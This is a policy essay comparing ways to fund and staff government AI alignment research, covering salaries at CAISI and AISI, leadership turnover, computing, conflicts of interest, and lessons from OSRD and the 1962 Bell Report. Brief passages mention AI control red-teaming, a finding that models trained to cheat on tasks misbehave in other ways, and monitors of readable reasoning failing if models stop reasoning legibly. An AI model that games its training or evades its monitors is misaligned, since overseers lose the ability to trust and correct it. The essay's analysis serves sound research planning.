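Federal pay has a ceiling. The top grade in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW* (2026), which covers the Dallas area, has ten steps, but the last three all pay $197,200. That is the rate for level IV of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for senior appointees, in the Office of Personnel Management (OPM)'s *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* (2026). Agencies can pay more for a few senior scientific posts, up to $228,000 under OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-SL/ST* (2026).

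CAISI uses NIST's performance-based pay system, one of the models that the National Academies committee considered for the Army's laboratory. Even so, NIST's December 2025 advertisement for an AI research scientist, *Apply on USAJobs*, offered at most $195,200, just below the 2026 pay ceiling.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) gets around the British civil service's pay scales by adding a "technical allowance" to the basic salary. *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, a 2026 AISI job advertisement, lists a base of £71,525 and an allowance of £73,475 for the highest-paid technical staff, so more than half of that £145,000 falls outside the normal scales. They also get a pension contribution worth about £20,700 a year.

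The table converts pounds at $1.33. The figure for frontier companies is a rough one from 2025, and the posts differ in seniority.

| Post | Salary in local currency | Salary in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI, AI research scientist | $120,579–$195,200 | $120,579–$195,200 |
| AISI, technical staff at all levels | £65,000–£145,000 | About $87,000–$193,000 |
| Argonne, AI and computing post | $94,486–$147,399 | $94,486–$147,399 |
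| Alan Turing Institute, two-year research post | £45,505–£51,465 | About $61,000–$69,000 |
| Frontier company, experienced safety researcher | Often $300,000 or more, plus stock | Often $300,000 or more, plus stock |

Contractor operation is supposed to allow higher pay, and the Army study assumed that contractors would pay about a third more than the government. But the post at Argonne National Laboratory, which a contractor runs, pays less than CAISSI's. One advertisement for what may be a more junior job doesn't disprove the general point, but it shows that a contractor that can pay more won't necessarily do so.

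The post at The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, is the closest of these to a university research job. It has the lowest salary in the table and requires eligibility for Developed Vetting, a high-level security clearance. Applicants for this clearance usually need at least ten years of recent residence in Britain, according to the AI Security Institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. This leaves the post with one of the smallest pools of candidates.

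### One researcher, several offers

Suppose an American in mid-career earns $150,000 at a university and studies whether AI models hide what they can do. (The salary is an assumption, to make the arithmetic concrete.)

Under a research contract or a grant, this researcher keeps their current job and salary of about $150,000. The funding mostly pays for assistants, equipment and time away from teaching.

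CAISI could pay the researcher up to $45,200 more than the university does and offer a chance to test models before their release. AISI's fifth level, at £105,000 to £115,000, would pay about the same as the university. The Argonne post would pay at least $2,600 less, though the laboratory has one of the world's largest supercomputers. A frontier company could pay twice the university salary.

If the researcher already earns $300,000 at a company, moving to CAISSI would cost them at least $104,800 a year, or more than $419,000 over four years, before counting any stock. Government laboratories can therefore outbid many universities for this person, but they can't match the companies. To compete, they need to recruit people before the companies do or offer them something other than money.

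Some researchers accept the pay cut. AISI's technical staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Geoffrey Irving left DeepMind to join AISI and later became its chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI*, he calls it his favorite job so far and says that its research leads to policy unusually directly. Contractors and grant holders seldom have that kind of influence, so it is an advantage of in-house work, at least while officials listen.

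CAISI advertised for US citizens only, whereas AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas. In the United States, a grant may be the only one of these arrangements open to a foreign researcher at a university.

### Turnover at the American center

CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, took over that month and resigned in July. A department official said the job had been interim from the outset, according to Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, and Commerce officials expected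 to name a successor within weeks. In November, the Associated Press reported that the center still had no permanent leader and had lost other staff.

The center may lose more of its senior staff. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information that the administration planned to transfer three senior officials from the center to the White House. They might continue similar work there, but a small center would still have to replace them or manage without them day to day.

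Transformer nevertheless reports a widespread belief that CAISSI has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead language model alignment at OpenAI. Both accounts could be true, because a center can lose its directors and keep its scientists. But Transformer's article appeared while Fall was still in charge, so it is poor evidence about the staff who remained in November.

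AISI has also lost leaders. Irving is leaving for family reasons and plans to start an alignment research nonprofit, and the institute's website lists Yarin Gal as a former research director. These exits look more like ordinary career moves than Burns's removal does. Grants and contracts are useful in such cases because they let a government keep working with people who can't or don't want to remain civil servants.

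Burns's removal may hurt recruitment more than any salary ceiling. Company researchers considering CAISSI now have to ask whether they could lose the job within a week because of a past employer. An official may be able to cancel a university researcher's grant-funded project, but the researcher would usually still have an employer.

Congress could make the center more stable by writing it into law, and in June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would do so. The bill limits how many "critical technical experts" the center can hire, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, proposed removing the limit but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right number.

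### Computing power and access to models

The arrangements differ as much in equipment as in pay.

| Arrangement | Computing power | Access to models |
|---|---|---|
| In-house laboratory | Ample at AISI; a small budget limits CAISSI | Unreleased models, if companies agree |
| Contractor-operated laboratory | Some of the largest public supercomputers | Downloadable models, and company models for some national security tests |
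| Research contract | The contractor's own, or whatever the agency adds | Depends on the contractor and the agency's agreements |
| Open grant | Whatever the grant buys, sometimes with cloud credits | Downloadable models and the versions companies sell |

A simple calculation shows why computing matters. The memory needed to hold a model is roughly

$$\text{memory} = \text{number of parameters} \times \text{bytes per parameter}$$

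In its job advertisement, AISI asks for experience with models of around 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. At two bytes each, the parameters take up 200 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, holds 80 gigabytes, so running the model takes three of them. Training it further by the standard method takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the software also stores intermediate values. That comes to 1,600 gigabytes, or at least 20 chips. A university group with eight chips could run this model but not fully retrain it, although the group could still use methods that need less memory because they adjust only a small part of the model.

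The National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in 2024, is meant to narrow that gap by giving researchers and students shared computing, data and software. The House committee voted 29–0 for a bill to put it into law. Obernolte argued that advanced research might otherwise happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies. AI Forge mainly offers money, which could pay for a lot of computing time.

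Neither program can supply a model that a company has not released, and a researcher who has only the public version of a commercial model can't examine its parameters. Comparing models from different companies is even harder, because companies usually keep their models' step-by-step reasoning from rivals. AISI, as a neutral government team, has access to this reasoning from several developers and can check whose is easiest to monitor, which no single frontier company could do.

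Irving thinks some research is easiest inside a company, such as work that requires training at full scale or complete access to the inner workings of the newest models. When he left DeepMind, he assumed most safety research worth doing was of this kind. He now calls that "a bad take" and argues that company teams tend to pursue a fairly narrow range of strategies.

Research on AI control supports him. When AISI began this work, no developer had such safeguards, so its researchers built simulated defenses and had another team attack them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors of this general kind. This shows that outsiders could study a useful defense before any company had one to share, though it doesn't prove that the companies learned from AISI.

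AISI's own staff also run many experiments on models that anyone can download. In one project they reproduced a finding that a model which learns to cheat on its training tasks can start to misbehave in other ways. A well-equipped grant holder could do the same work.

### Does paperwork keep good researchers away?

Some people in the alignment field argue that government money does more harm than good. They say that applications and reports take up researchers' time, and that the best people either stay away or change their work to suit the funder.

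The Alignment Project is a partial test of whether grants can attract researchers. Its applicants came from 42 countries, and the UK AI Security Institute funded fewer than one in 13 of them, so the project had no shortage of applicants.

Some of the winners could probably have found money elsewhere. They include Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, economists who study how rules and information shape behavior. They want to apply this work to AI systems, for instance to work out what a system should remember and forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose outcomes should be easier to predict. Another grant went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, for a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

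These are strong researchers, and several come from outside the alignment field, as the fund had hoped. But AISI chose those projects to illustrate its announcement, so they are probably among the most impressive. The fund also kept its first application short and offered computing as well as cash. Its success is evidence that good people will apply to a well-designed government program, but we can learn little from it about how many would put up with a slow one.

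The objection applies more strongly to government jobs, at least in the United States. NIST hires for CAISI under "direct-hire authority", which lets it skip the usual ranking of candidates and the preference for veterans. Applicants must still limit their résumés to two pages, and reviewers won't read beyond that. Those who get the job must pass a drug test, and they must disclose their finances within 30 days and every year after that. They may also have to serve a trial year, after which they lose the job unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping them "advances the public interest."

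Some of these rules have a good purpose. A tester who owns shares in an AI company has a conflict of interest, and the public should want the agency to know about it. The trial year is harder to defend because NIST says the center faces a severe shortage of candidates, especially since the people it most needs would give up $100,000 a year to join.

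## Who could bend the research or its findings?

Three groups can bend publicly funded research: the contractors and companies that do the work or are judged by it, the officials who control its budget, and the established researchers who decide which ideas deserve money. Any of them can influence it early, by choosing the problems and the people, or late, by changing or withholding a result. Early influence is harder to detect because nobody has to falsify anything.

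### Contracts for the committee's own institutions

OSRD's founders had a conflict of interest, because four of them came from MIT, Harvard, Caltech and Bell Labs. According to Gross and Sampat, the founders recruited other scientists largely from their personal networks. MIT later received 64.9% of the money for radar, or about $102 million, and Harvard came second with 10%. Caltech received most of the money for rockets, another of the largest programs.

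Some programs were much less concentrated than radar:

| Program | Contracts | Largest contractor | Share of the five largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | 183, worth $156.9 million | MIT, 64.9% | 88.6% |
| Atomic fission | 100, worth $14.4 million | University of California, 30.4% | 73.8% |
| Malaria | 78, worth $4.8 million | University of Chicago, 15.8% | 50.4% |

California and Chicago each won a large share without having a member on the original committee. These figures are consistent with favoritism, but equally consistent with a committee that knew where the best physicists worked.

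Irvin Stewart, OSRD's executive secretary, defended concentrating contracts in a few institutions on grounds of speed, which he wrote "hung like a sword over the head of the Committee." The leaders expected criticism for this but decided that performance mattered more. This defense holds up well for most contracts, which went to teams that already had the staff and equipment. It is weaker for the biggest contract, because MIT had to bring in physicists from other universities.

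OSRD limited what contractors could gain. It paid them no profit, and about 86% of the radar money came with the clause that gave the government control of any patents. MIT still gained staff, equipment and a reputation in a new field. A funder today could keep expert members on its committee but bar them from any decision about their own employer. It could also ask uninvolved scientists to review the largest awards, as NDRC did for uranium.

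### The Bell Report

By the early 1960s the US government was spending more than $10 billion a year on research and development, up from about $100 million before World War II. About 80% of the money went to outside organizations. President John F. Kennedy asked for a review, which led to the Bureau of the Budget's *Report to the President on Government Contracting for Research and Development* (1962), usually called the Bell Report after the budget director, David Bell. It recommended that the government keep relying heavily on contractors, but it also explained how contracting could leave officials unable to judge what they were buying.

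Contractors offered scientists better pay, better facilities and more interesting problems, so many of the best people left the government or never joined it. Government laboratories were left with routine work. They also had to help evaluate the growing number of contractors, usually without extra staff, which left less time for research and made the jobs even less attractive. Contractors' scientists could often take their advice straight to senior officials, while government scientists had to go through the hierarchy. An agency that could always hire a contractor also had less reason to fix its own laboratories.

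Each decision to hire a contractor might be sensible, but together they could leave an agency with nobody able to question a contractor's advice, which would then become "de facto technical decisionmaking". The Bureau of the Budget also noticed that officials without good technical criteria tend to check instead whether a contractor followed administrative and financial procedures. Alignment research is especially exposed to this problem because it has no agreed tests of safety, so an agency without strong researchers might check little more than whether the final report arrived on time.

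The review described three kinds of conflict of interest:

- A consultant might advise the government on a decision that affected the consultant's own employer.
- The same people might sit on the boards of several organizations that advised the government or competed for its contracts.
- An organization might advise on a weapons system and then seek a contract to build part of it.

It warned that nonprofits could have the third kind of conflict too, because their managers want the organization to survive and grow.

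The review's main remedy was to make the government a better employer and a "sophisticated buyer". It called for salaries comparable to those in private work, more challenging assignments, and laboratory directors with more authority and some discretionary money. It opposed arbitrary limits on contracting, but said that full-time officials should always decide what research to buy, from whom and at what cost, and that each agency should write a code of conduct. It also suggested "government institutes", which would have their own boards and pay systems but remain under a cabinet officer or agency head.

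The reviewers sent questionnaires to 10 agencies and 71 research sites and held interviews at 28 sites. They had stronger evidence about pay than about how far the government's competence had declined. But the heads of the Defense Department, NASA and the Atomic Energy Commission, which did most of the contracting, helped present the findings, and they had little reason to invent a weakness in their own agencies.

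Seven years later, GAO's *Need For Improved Guidelines In Contracting For Research With Government-Sponsored Nonprofit Contractors* reported that federal research capability had improved, partly because of better salaries. Outside organizations still handled about 80% of the money, so an agency can apparently rebuild its expertise without contracting less. But the government had not acted on the proposed institutes.

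Bell also argued at a House hearing in 1962 that an agency finds out which skills it needs to keep only by developing things, according to Acquisition Talk's *Government in-house talent and the Bell Report of 1962*. He concluded that an agency's own work should overlap with its contractors'. That is a good reason for AISI to do alignment research as well as pay for it. Someone who has tried to build a monitor for an AI model will more easily spot a weak proposal for one.

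### Conflicts of interest at FFRDCs

FFRDCs were supposed to avoid many of these conflicts by giving up manufacturing and most outside business. GAO's *Federally Funded R&D Centers* (1996) examined how well the Defense Department enforced those restrictions at its 11 centers, which had planned funding of about $1.2 billion that year.

The auditors found that the centers' trustees had many ties to industry, universities and government. The department required each center to have an approved conflict-of-interest policy for its trustees but let each sponsoring office design the safeguards, and some were stricter than others. The department also exerted little control over the work that centers' parent organizations did for other customers. Two operators, the Aerospace Corporation and MITRE, had spent some of their government fees on entertainment and on personal expenses for company officers.

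The sponsoring offices also decided whether to renew a center's contract without competition. Their reviews were extensive but did not include formal market surveys of who else could do the job. An office that had relied on a center for years therefore had little information about the alternatives when it judged whether it still needed that center.

The department thought the risk of abuse was low. GAO had found weak safeguards and some questionable spending, but it had not shown that a center slanted its advice. Slanted advice is hard to detect afterwards, though, particularly if the center knows more about the subject than its sponsor. A new center for testing AI should have one published set of rules for its trustees, including a ban on holding shares in frontier companies. Someone other than the center's main customer should decide whether to renew it.

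### Frontier companies as funders, advisers and hosts

Companies help pay for public alignment research. OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project is $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million. If all of it went to the fund's first round, it covered roughly a fifth of the £27 million awarded. UK AISI also lists Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as backers, but does not say what they contributed.

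Since each backer can score proposals by its own criteria, a company could favor research that improves its products, or pass over a project likely to embarrass it, without interfering with anyone's results. Public and philanthropic backers can still fund a project that a company dislikes, so the risk grows with the companies' share of the money. The simplest protection is for companies to pay into a common pool and not help choose the winners. Publishing each backer's contribution and the projects it funded would also help, because outsiders could look for a pattern in its choices.

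AI Forge lets companies help set the agenda. Eight frontier companies helped develop its list of challenges, according to Matthew Marge, the program's manager, in *Launching University RFI and Critical AI Challenges Report* (2026). Marge wants to pair university research with the companies' computing power and models.

Letting companies help choose research problems is useful because they know which problems remain unsolved in their newest systems, and a university could waste a year on one that they have already solved. The program's original research areas are good subjects, but progress in any of them would also make the companies' products easier to sell to the armed forces. The risk is that the program will neglect subjects no company would suggest, such as how often companies' own safety claims turn out to be wrong. A funder could reserve part of the budget for problems chosen without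 the companies.

Companies probably have the most influence through their control of access to their models. Because CAISSI's testing is voluntary, a company unhappy with a published finding could send its next model late or offer a version that is harder to study. Even if no company does this, testers who expect it may soften their reports. Radar researchers did not have this problem, because the armed forces wanted to know when a set failed. The legal remedy is to require access, so that a company cannot punish a tester by withdrawing it.

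In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside the companies. Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to an employee's, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
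|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within an agreed scope |
| Who publishes? | METR | Each assessor |
| What can the company remove? | Narrow redactions | Confidential information |
| Other influence over publication | No veto | Can request a delay |

Under both arrangements, the assessor writes the report, which is better than letting the company choose which findings to include in its own safety document. But delaying a warning from the week before a model's release to the month after can matter as much as deleting it. METR's terms are not standard at Anthropic, whose other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

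An AI company that invites outside assessors can decline to invite them back. Anthropic compares METR's staff to examiners who work inside a bank, but bank examiners have a legal right to be there. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators, on the grounds that safety claims rely entirely on the companies' own tests or on testers they have selected. "Entirely" is too strong, given the work of AISI and CAISI, but the problem is real. An evaluator whose income does not depend on the company can risk losing its goodwill, although it would still need access to the model.

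### The government of the day

NIST, which now houses CAISI, has faced political pressure over a test before. In the early 1950s, when it was called the National Bureau of Standards, its scientists tested AD-X2, a powder sold to extend the life of car batteries, and found that it did not work. The manufacturer complained to politicians. In 1953 the new commerce secretary, Sinclair Weeks, forced the Bureau's director, Allen Astin, to resign, arguing that the scientists had given too little weight to satisfied customers.

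Scientists protested, and some of the Bureau's staff threatened to leave. Weeks kept Astin on while a committee of the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the tests. The committee supported the Bureau, and Astin stayed until 1969. He kept his job partly because other laboratories could buy the same powder and repeat the experiment, which few outsiders could do with a test of an unreleased AI model.

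Reuters, citing The Information, reported in October 2026 that about six months earlier Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross, the White House's science and cyber chiefs, to help manage CAISI. Three senior officials were due to move to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed that the center's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI.

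The Associated Press's November story about informal reporting to the White House, carried by ABC News, relies on two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the AI industry, or make political decisions about risks such as biological weapons. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would carry out policy in the public's interest. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and perhaps more money.

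The supporters have a reasonable case. A warning is of little use if nobody with power reads it, and the center's budget is small for its job. Elected leaders are also entitled to set its priorities. Senator Kilgore wanted that kind of control over postwar science, and the Bell Report insisted that officials responsible to the President and Congress should run research programs. The danger comes when those officials can also decide what a test found or whether anyone hears about it. The June pause in the center's public reports is evidence of control over publication, but no public evidence shows that anyone has changed a result.

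A workable rule would let political leaders choose which models and dangers to test but leave the conclusions to the scientists. The scientists could record their findings before officials saw them and send a copy to the relevant committees of Congress. Officials could then disagree in public or withhold dangerous details, but they could not quietly rewrite the result. The House bill to put the center into law would also authorize its funding, according to Roll Call. That would make the center harder to close or ignore, but protecting its findings would take explicit rules on who may change or withhold them. Britain has reason to adopt similar rules, because AISI is part of a government department and ministers change.

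The White House has less direct control over university researchers, but grants no longer protect them as well as they did. In April 2025 NSF began ending grants that did not fit its new priorities, including some on misinformation, a subject close to alignment research on whether AI models can manipulate people. In August 2025 President Trump signed *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*, an executive order that requires senior political appointees to review new funding calls and awards, and treats peer reviewers' recommendations as advisory. The rules that OMB proposed in May 2026 would also make it easier to end existing grants.

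The administration argues that elected officials should answer for how the government spends public money. Peer reviewers don't face voters, and agencies have always been able to choose broad subjects. But an appointee who reviews individual awards can do much more than that. Applicants may also start to avoid topics and words they expect an appointee to dislike, and this would leave no record because there would be no proposal to reject.

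A grant holder's best protection is to have several independent funders. The Alignment Project, for instance, does not depend on any single government for all of its money. The companies in its coalition make it less dependent on governments, but they also have their own interests, which is another reason to keep them out of project selection.

### Established researchers

Scientists can also steer a field toward their own ideas, usually without meaning to. The people best qualified to judge a proposal have often spent years on a particular approach. They may be right that a rival approach is weak, or they may think so only because they have never worked on it. They may also compete with the applicant for money and students. OSRD's reliance on personal networks made this kind of steering more likely, because people tend to know others who think as they do.

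Kevin Boudreau, Eva Guinan, Karim Lakhani and a colleague tested part of this in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016). They randomly assigned proposals from a medical research competition to 142 scientists, who produced 2,130 evaluations. They measured novelty by whether a proposal combined subjects that earlier papers had not. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. They also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, perhaps because experts notice more flaws in work they know well. The experiment did not follow the proposals to see which would have succeeded, so some of the novel ones may have deserved their low scores.

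Alignment research is a small field, so a few people can strongly influence it. Many of its leading researchers have worked at the same handful of companies and nonprofits. A panel drawn from one side of a dispute over methods might reject the other side's best idea. AI Forge's limit of one abstract per university may also favor the professors with the most standing on campus.

The people who write a call for proposals can narrow a field before reviewers see any proposals. Sabrina Howell, Jason Rathje, John Van Reenen and Jun Wong studied this problem in *Opening up Military Innovation* (2021), using the US Air Force's research awards to small firms. In conventional competitions, the Air Force specified the technology it wanted. In 2018 it began to run open competitions alongside them, in which firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force might use.

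Howell and colleagues used the evaluators' scores to compare firms that barely won awards with firms that barely lost. Comparing all winners with all losers would have been misleading, because firms that win are probably better to begin with. Firms that barely won and barely lost should be similar in most respects apart from the award, so a later difference between them probably reflects the award's effect.

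Winning an open competition made a firm more likely to raise venture capital and to win later military contracts outside the small-business program. Winning a conventional competition had neither benefit, but made a firm more likely to win further awards from the small-business program. Open competitions also attracted younger firms with less experience of military work. Howell and colleagues tested whether these newcomers explained the whole difference and found that openness itself also seemed to matter.

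This is better evidence than most research on funding methods provides, because one agency used both approaches at the same time. But the firms were developing products, and investment and military sales are poor measures of success for a theorem about supervising AI. The study is also about who chooses the problem, so it provides little evidence on how to select reviewers, which matters because an open call can still fail if every reviewer prefers the same approach.

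A funder could therefore run an open call as well as listing chosen problems, and ask reviewers from neighboring fields, such as computer security or economics, to score proposals with alignment specialists. The specialists would catch technical mistakes, while the outsiders would have less invested in the field's disputes. Term limits for reviewers would keep any one group from controlling the money for long. A second round of the Alignment Project, if there is one, could test these ideas by assigning proposals at random to different kinds of panel.

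## Which alignment work should go to which arrangement?

Governments with a hard technical problem often look to the Manhattan Project as a model. Gross and Sampat write that Project Apollo, the War on Cancer and Operation Warp Speed all drew on it. In 2010 the innovation scholars David Mowery, Richard Nelson and Ben Martin objected to applying that model to climate research. The bomb project and the Moon landing each had a specific goal and a single customer, the US government. Climate technology has to suit a huge number of users with different needs, many of whom own equipment that still works. Private companies will install much of it, and nobody sets priorities for all the countries and organizations doing the research.

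### Testing the wartime comparison

Gross and Sampat largely agree but point out that the bomb was only one part of the wartime effort. OSRD ran dozens of programs for many users, so it may be a better guide to problems like climate change. They compare such problems on six features. The alignment column below applies those features to a problem they did not consider, and its entries are open to dispute.

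| Feature | Manhattan Project and Apollo | OSRD | Climate change | COVID-19 | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One specific technical solution? | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Who are the users? | One customer | Many, within the military | Many | Many | A few companies that build models, and many people who use them |
| Is coordination with other agencies and countries valuable? | Not much | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
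| Must users change their practices? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Large private role in deployment? | No | No | Yes | In some areas | Yes |
| Existing equipment to replace or upgrade | Little | Little | A lot | Little | Probably little |

Alignment clearly shares only the last feature with the Manhattan Project. It shares four with OSRD and is perhaps closest to the COVID-19 response, where private companies also played a major role.

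The entry on equipment is the least certain. Companies can usually run a new way to train or monitor a model in the data centers they already have. But they would resist a method that required them to abandon today's kind of model, much as the owner of a new coal plant resists closing it, because it would make years of their work worthless.

Counting matches also gives the role of private companies the same weight as every other feature, though it is probably the one that matters most for alignment. The military, OSRD's main customer, could buy a radar set and order its own people to use it. In AI, a frontier company does much of the relevant research, builds the product, and decides whether to adopt safety methods developed by others.

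### Two differences the table leaves out

Frontier companies also own most of the equipment. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a mid-2025 policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, suggests that a government cluster for checking frontier models might need only 128 to 512 advanced chips. The memo compares this with the 16,000 that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 and the 200,000 in a cluster owned by xAI. A government can therefore afford to test these models, but would struggle to build competing ones.

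This weakens the case for copying OSRD's contracts. OSRD paid institutions enough to make it worth lending their best people. Today a $1.5 million contract could occupy a university group for a year, but it would be negligible to a frontier company. To get a reluctant company to cooperate, governments will probably have to pass a law or offer something else it wants, such as the government as a customer.

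The other difference is that alignment may have less basic research to draw on than OSRD did. Vannevar Bush argued that OSRD's successes had depended on basic research from before the war, for example in medicine and nuclear physics.

The uranium program is a partial counterexample, because physicists had discovered fission only shortly before the war and OSRD paid for fundamental research on it. But the physicists knew which quantities to measure. Once they had measured how readily uranium nuclei split, they could estimate how much uranium a bomb would need. Alignment researchers have no agreed quantity they could measure to determine whether a powerful system is safe. They are in a weaker position than the wartime chemists who knew what penicillin did and had samples of it, but still failed to find a practical way to synthesize it.

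Some parts of alignment have more existing knowledge to build on than others. Testers who check whether a model can break into a computer can use decades of work on computer security, and a successful break-in is easy to recognize. Wartime methods suit that work better than they suit the search for a theory of how to supervise a system more capable than its supervisors.

Bush called OSRD a "richly suggestive guide for other undertakings", but in *Science, The Endless Frontier* he urged caution in carrying wartime methods over to peacetime. He was arguing there for scientists' autonomy, so he had a reason to play down what central direction had achieved, but his warning is still fair. OSRD is a useful source of methods to try, though its record is weak evidence that they will work.

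### Should funders recruit researchers directly?

*Industrializing a small field*, an August 2026 essay on AI verification (checking what an AI developer is doing without having to trust the developer), draws a narrower lesson from the war. According to the essay, British scientists worked out that a bomb would need only a few kilograms of uranium, not the tons estimated earlier. They sent their report to Lyman Briggs, the head of the American uranium committee, who locked it in his safe without showing it to the committee. The physicist Mark Oliphant had to fly to the United States and press the case in person.

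The essay credits Bush with similar initiative, because he secured Roosevelt's support and then recruited leading scientists himself. AI safety funders, by contrast, mostly publish a call and wait for applications. Work on verification has borrowed an idea from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, that of a "covert adversary" who will cheat only if the risk of getting caught is low enough. Yet the essay reports no public sign that any AI safety funder had offered them money to continue. The Alignment Project does fund several cryptographers, but only one of its grants is explicitly for verification.

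Private approaches would leave no public trace, so this is weak evidence that funders never make them. The essay also presents the Manhattan Project as the model, although its best material is about what Bush did before the Army took over. Its practical advice is still good and easy to follow, since a program manager could call twenty senior cryptographers in a week. But direct recruitment favors people the funder already knows, as it did at OSRD, so someone outside the funder's circle should help draw up the list.

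### Matching the work to the arrangement

Gross and Sampat reconstruct the reasoning OSRD seems to have used to organize its programs. It concentrated interdependent work, such as radar, and spread out work that teams could do separately, such as making and testing malaria drugs. When the answer was uncertain and time was short, it pursued rival approaches at the same time. Where the science was further along, it could improve a technology step by step, as it did with radar after the British supplied the magnetron.

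These rules come from four programs, and they describe what OSRD did, which may not have been the best choice. But they have a logic that does not depend on the war. The case for rival approaches is partly arithmetic. If each of *n* approaches has the same chance *p* of working, and they succeed or fail independently, then

$$P(\text{at least one works}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If five approaches each have a 20% chance of success and their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%. That chance can be much lower if the approaches tend to fail together. For example, several ways of monitoring AI depend on reading a model's step-by-step reasoning, and all of them would fail if models stopped reasoning in readable text. Five monitors of that kind might be little better than one. A funder should therefore check which assumptions each project depends on, and fund projects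 that depend on different ones.

Applying these rules to the five kinds of alignment work gives the following assignments.

| Kind of work | Linked or separable? | Main arrangement | Useful addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing unreleased models | Linked | In-house team | Standing contracts for busy periods |
| Testing that needs classified knowledge | Linked | Contractor-operated national laboratories | A second laboratory to repeat key tests |
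| Shared test tools and standards | Separable by subject, with a common core | Research contracts | In-house team to own the core |
| Applied research on training and monitoring | Mostly separable | Several rival research contracts | Open grants for unexpected ideas |
| Theory | Separable | Open grants | Direct recruitment from neighboring fields |

Testing unreleased models is linked work because the same few people need the developer's trust, the secure computers and the results of earlier tests. A weakness found in one test may change what the team tries next, and in-house staff can make that change without amending a contract. Spreading the work among ten universities would also give ten groups access to a model that the developer wants to protect.

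Classified testing should stay at the national laboratories, which already have the necessary knowledge. Funding a fixed number of specialists there each year would be more dependable than borrowing people through the TRAINS taskforce.

Test tools need a mixed arrangement. One contractor can write a chemistry test while another writes a cybersecurity test, but somebody has to make the results comparable. OSRD's medical branch faced this problem in the malaria program and gave its scattered laboratories standard testing protocols. A government team could maintain the common software, hold the secret questions, and buy most of the rest from contractors.

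Applied research is the best candidate for OSRD-style contracts, with several teams trying different methods and a manager who can end the projects that fail. When one method starts to work, the funder should keep the same team improving it, much as NDRC did with radar. The funder should also pay the researchers to spend time with companies that might use the method. Gross and Sampat found that OSRD helped with deployment when a technology was hard to fit into existing practice, which is likely to be true of a new safeguard inside a commercial AI product.

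Theory is the easiest alignment work to spread across institutions. Theorists in different cities can work on separate proofs, and a grant lets each follow a problem that no official would have thought to specify. NDRC refused to divide the Radiation Laboratory in order to protect a set of closely connected engineering projects, but the laboratory's historian, Henry Guerlac, noted that some kinds of fundamental research could be dispersed more easily.

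Deciding how much theory to fund is harder. Bush's first condition for any OSRD project was that it would help win the war, so he put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets, which he saw as weapons for a later war. By that standard, a funder who expects dangerous AI within three years would spend little on a ten-year program of mathematics. But OSRD made an exception for fission because its potential impact was so large, and there is a similar case for funding alignment theory. If present methods will not work on much more capable systems, it would be a mistake to fund only quick improvements to them.

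### The American proposals

Current American proposals differ on which arrangement should grow. They are compatible in principle, though they would compete for the same money.

| Proposal | Arrangement | Yearly cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Laboratory | FFRDC | A few tens of millions of dollars for a small version; perhaps $130 million for a large one | Policy memo |
| National center for AI reliability and security | Larger in-house center | $67 million to $155 million, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up | Policy memo |
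| AI Security and Innovation Act | In-house center, written into law | $20 million authorized | Approved by a House committee on June 25, 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | In-house center, plus licensed private auditors | $100 million authorized for the center | Discussion draft; its sponsors introduced one part as a separate bill in July 2026 |
| Larger grant programs | Open grants | Depends on the program | Would need new money or cuts elsewhere |

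The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a new federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) for the Commerce Department. Its best argument is about hiring. According to the memo, new PhDs at AI companies often receive twice the pay cap that applies to most federal employees, and senior researchers at least five times the cap. An FFRDC could pay more than the cap and offer the freedom to publish. Many company researchers lack that freedom, and some are already giving up large salaries to regain it.

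The small version would have dozens of researchers and support staff. For the full version, the memo cites the Software Engineering Institute, a Defense Department center with about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. Recent FFRDCs have taken about 18 months to set up from first announcement. At the recent pace of one major model every five weeks, companies would release about 15 more before the laboratory opened.

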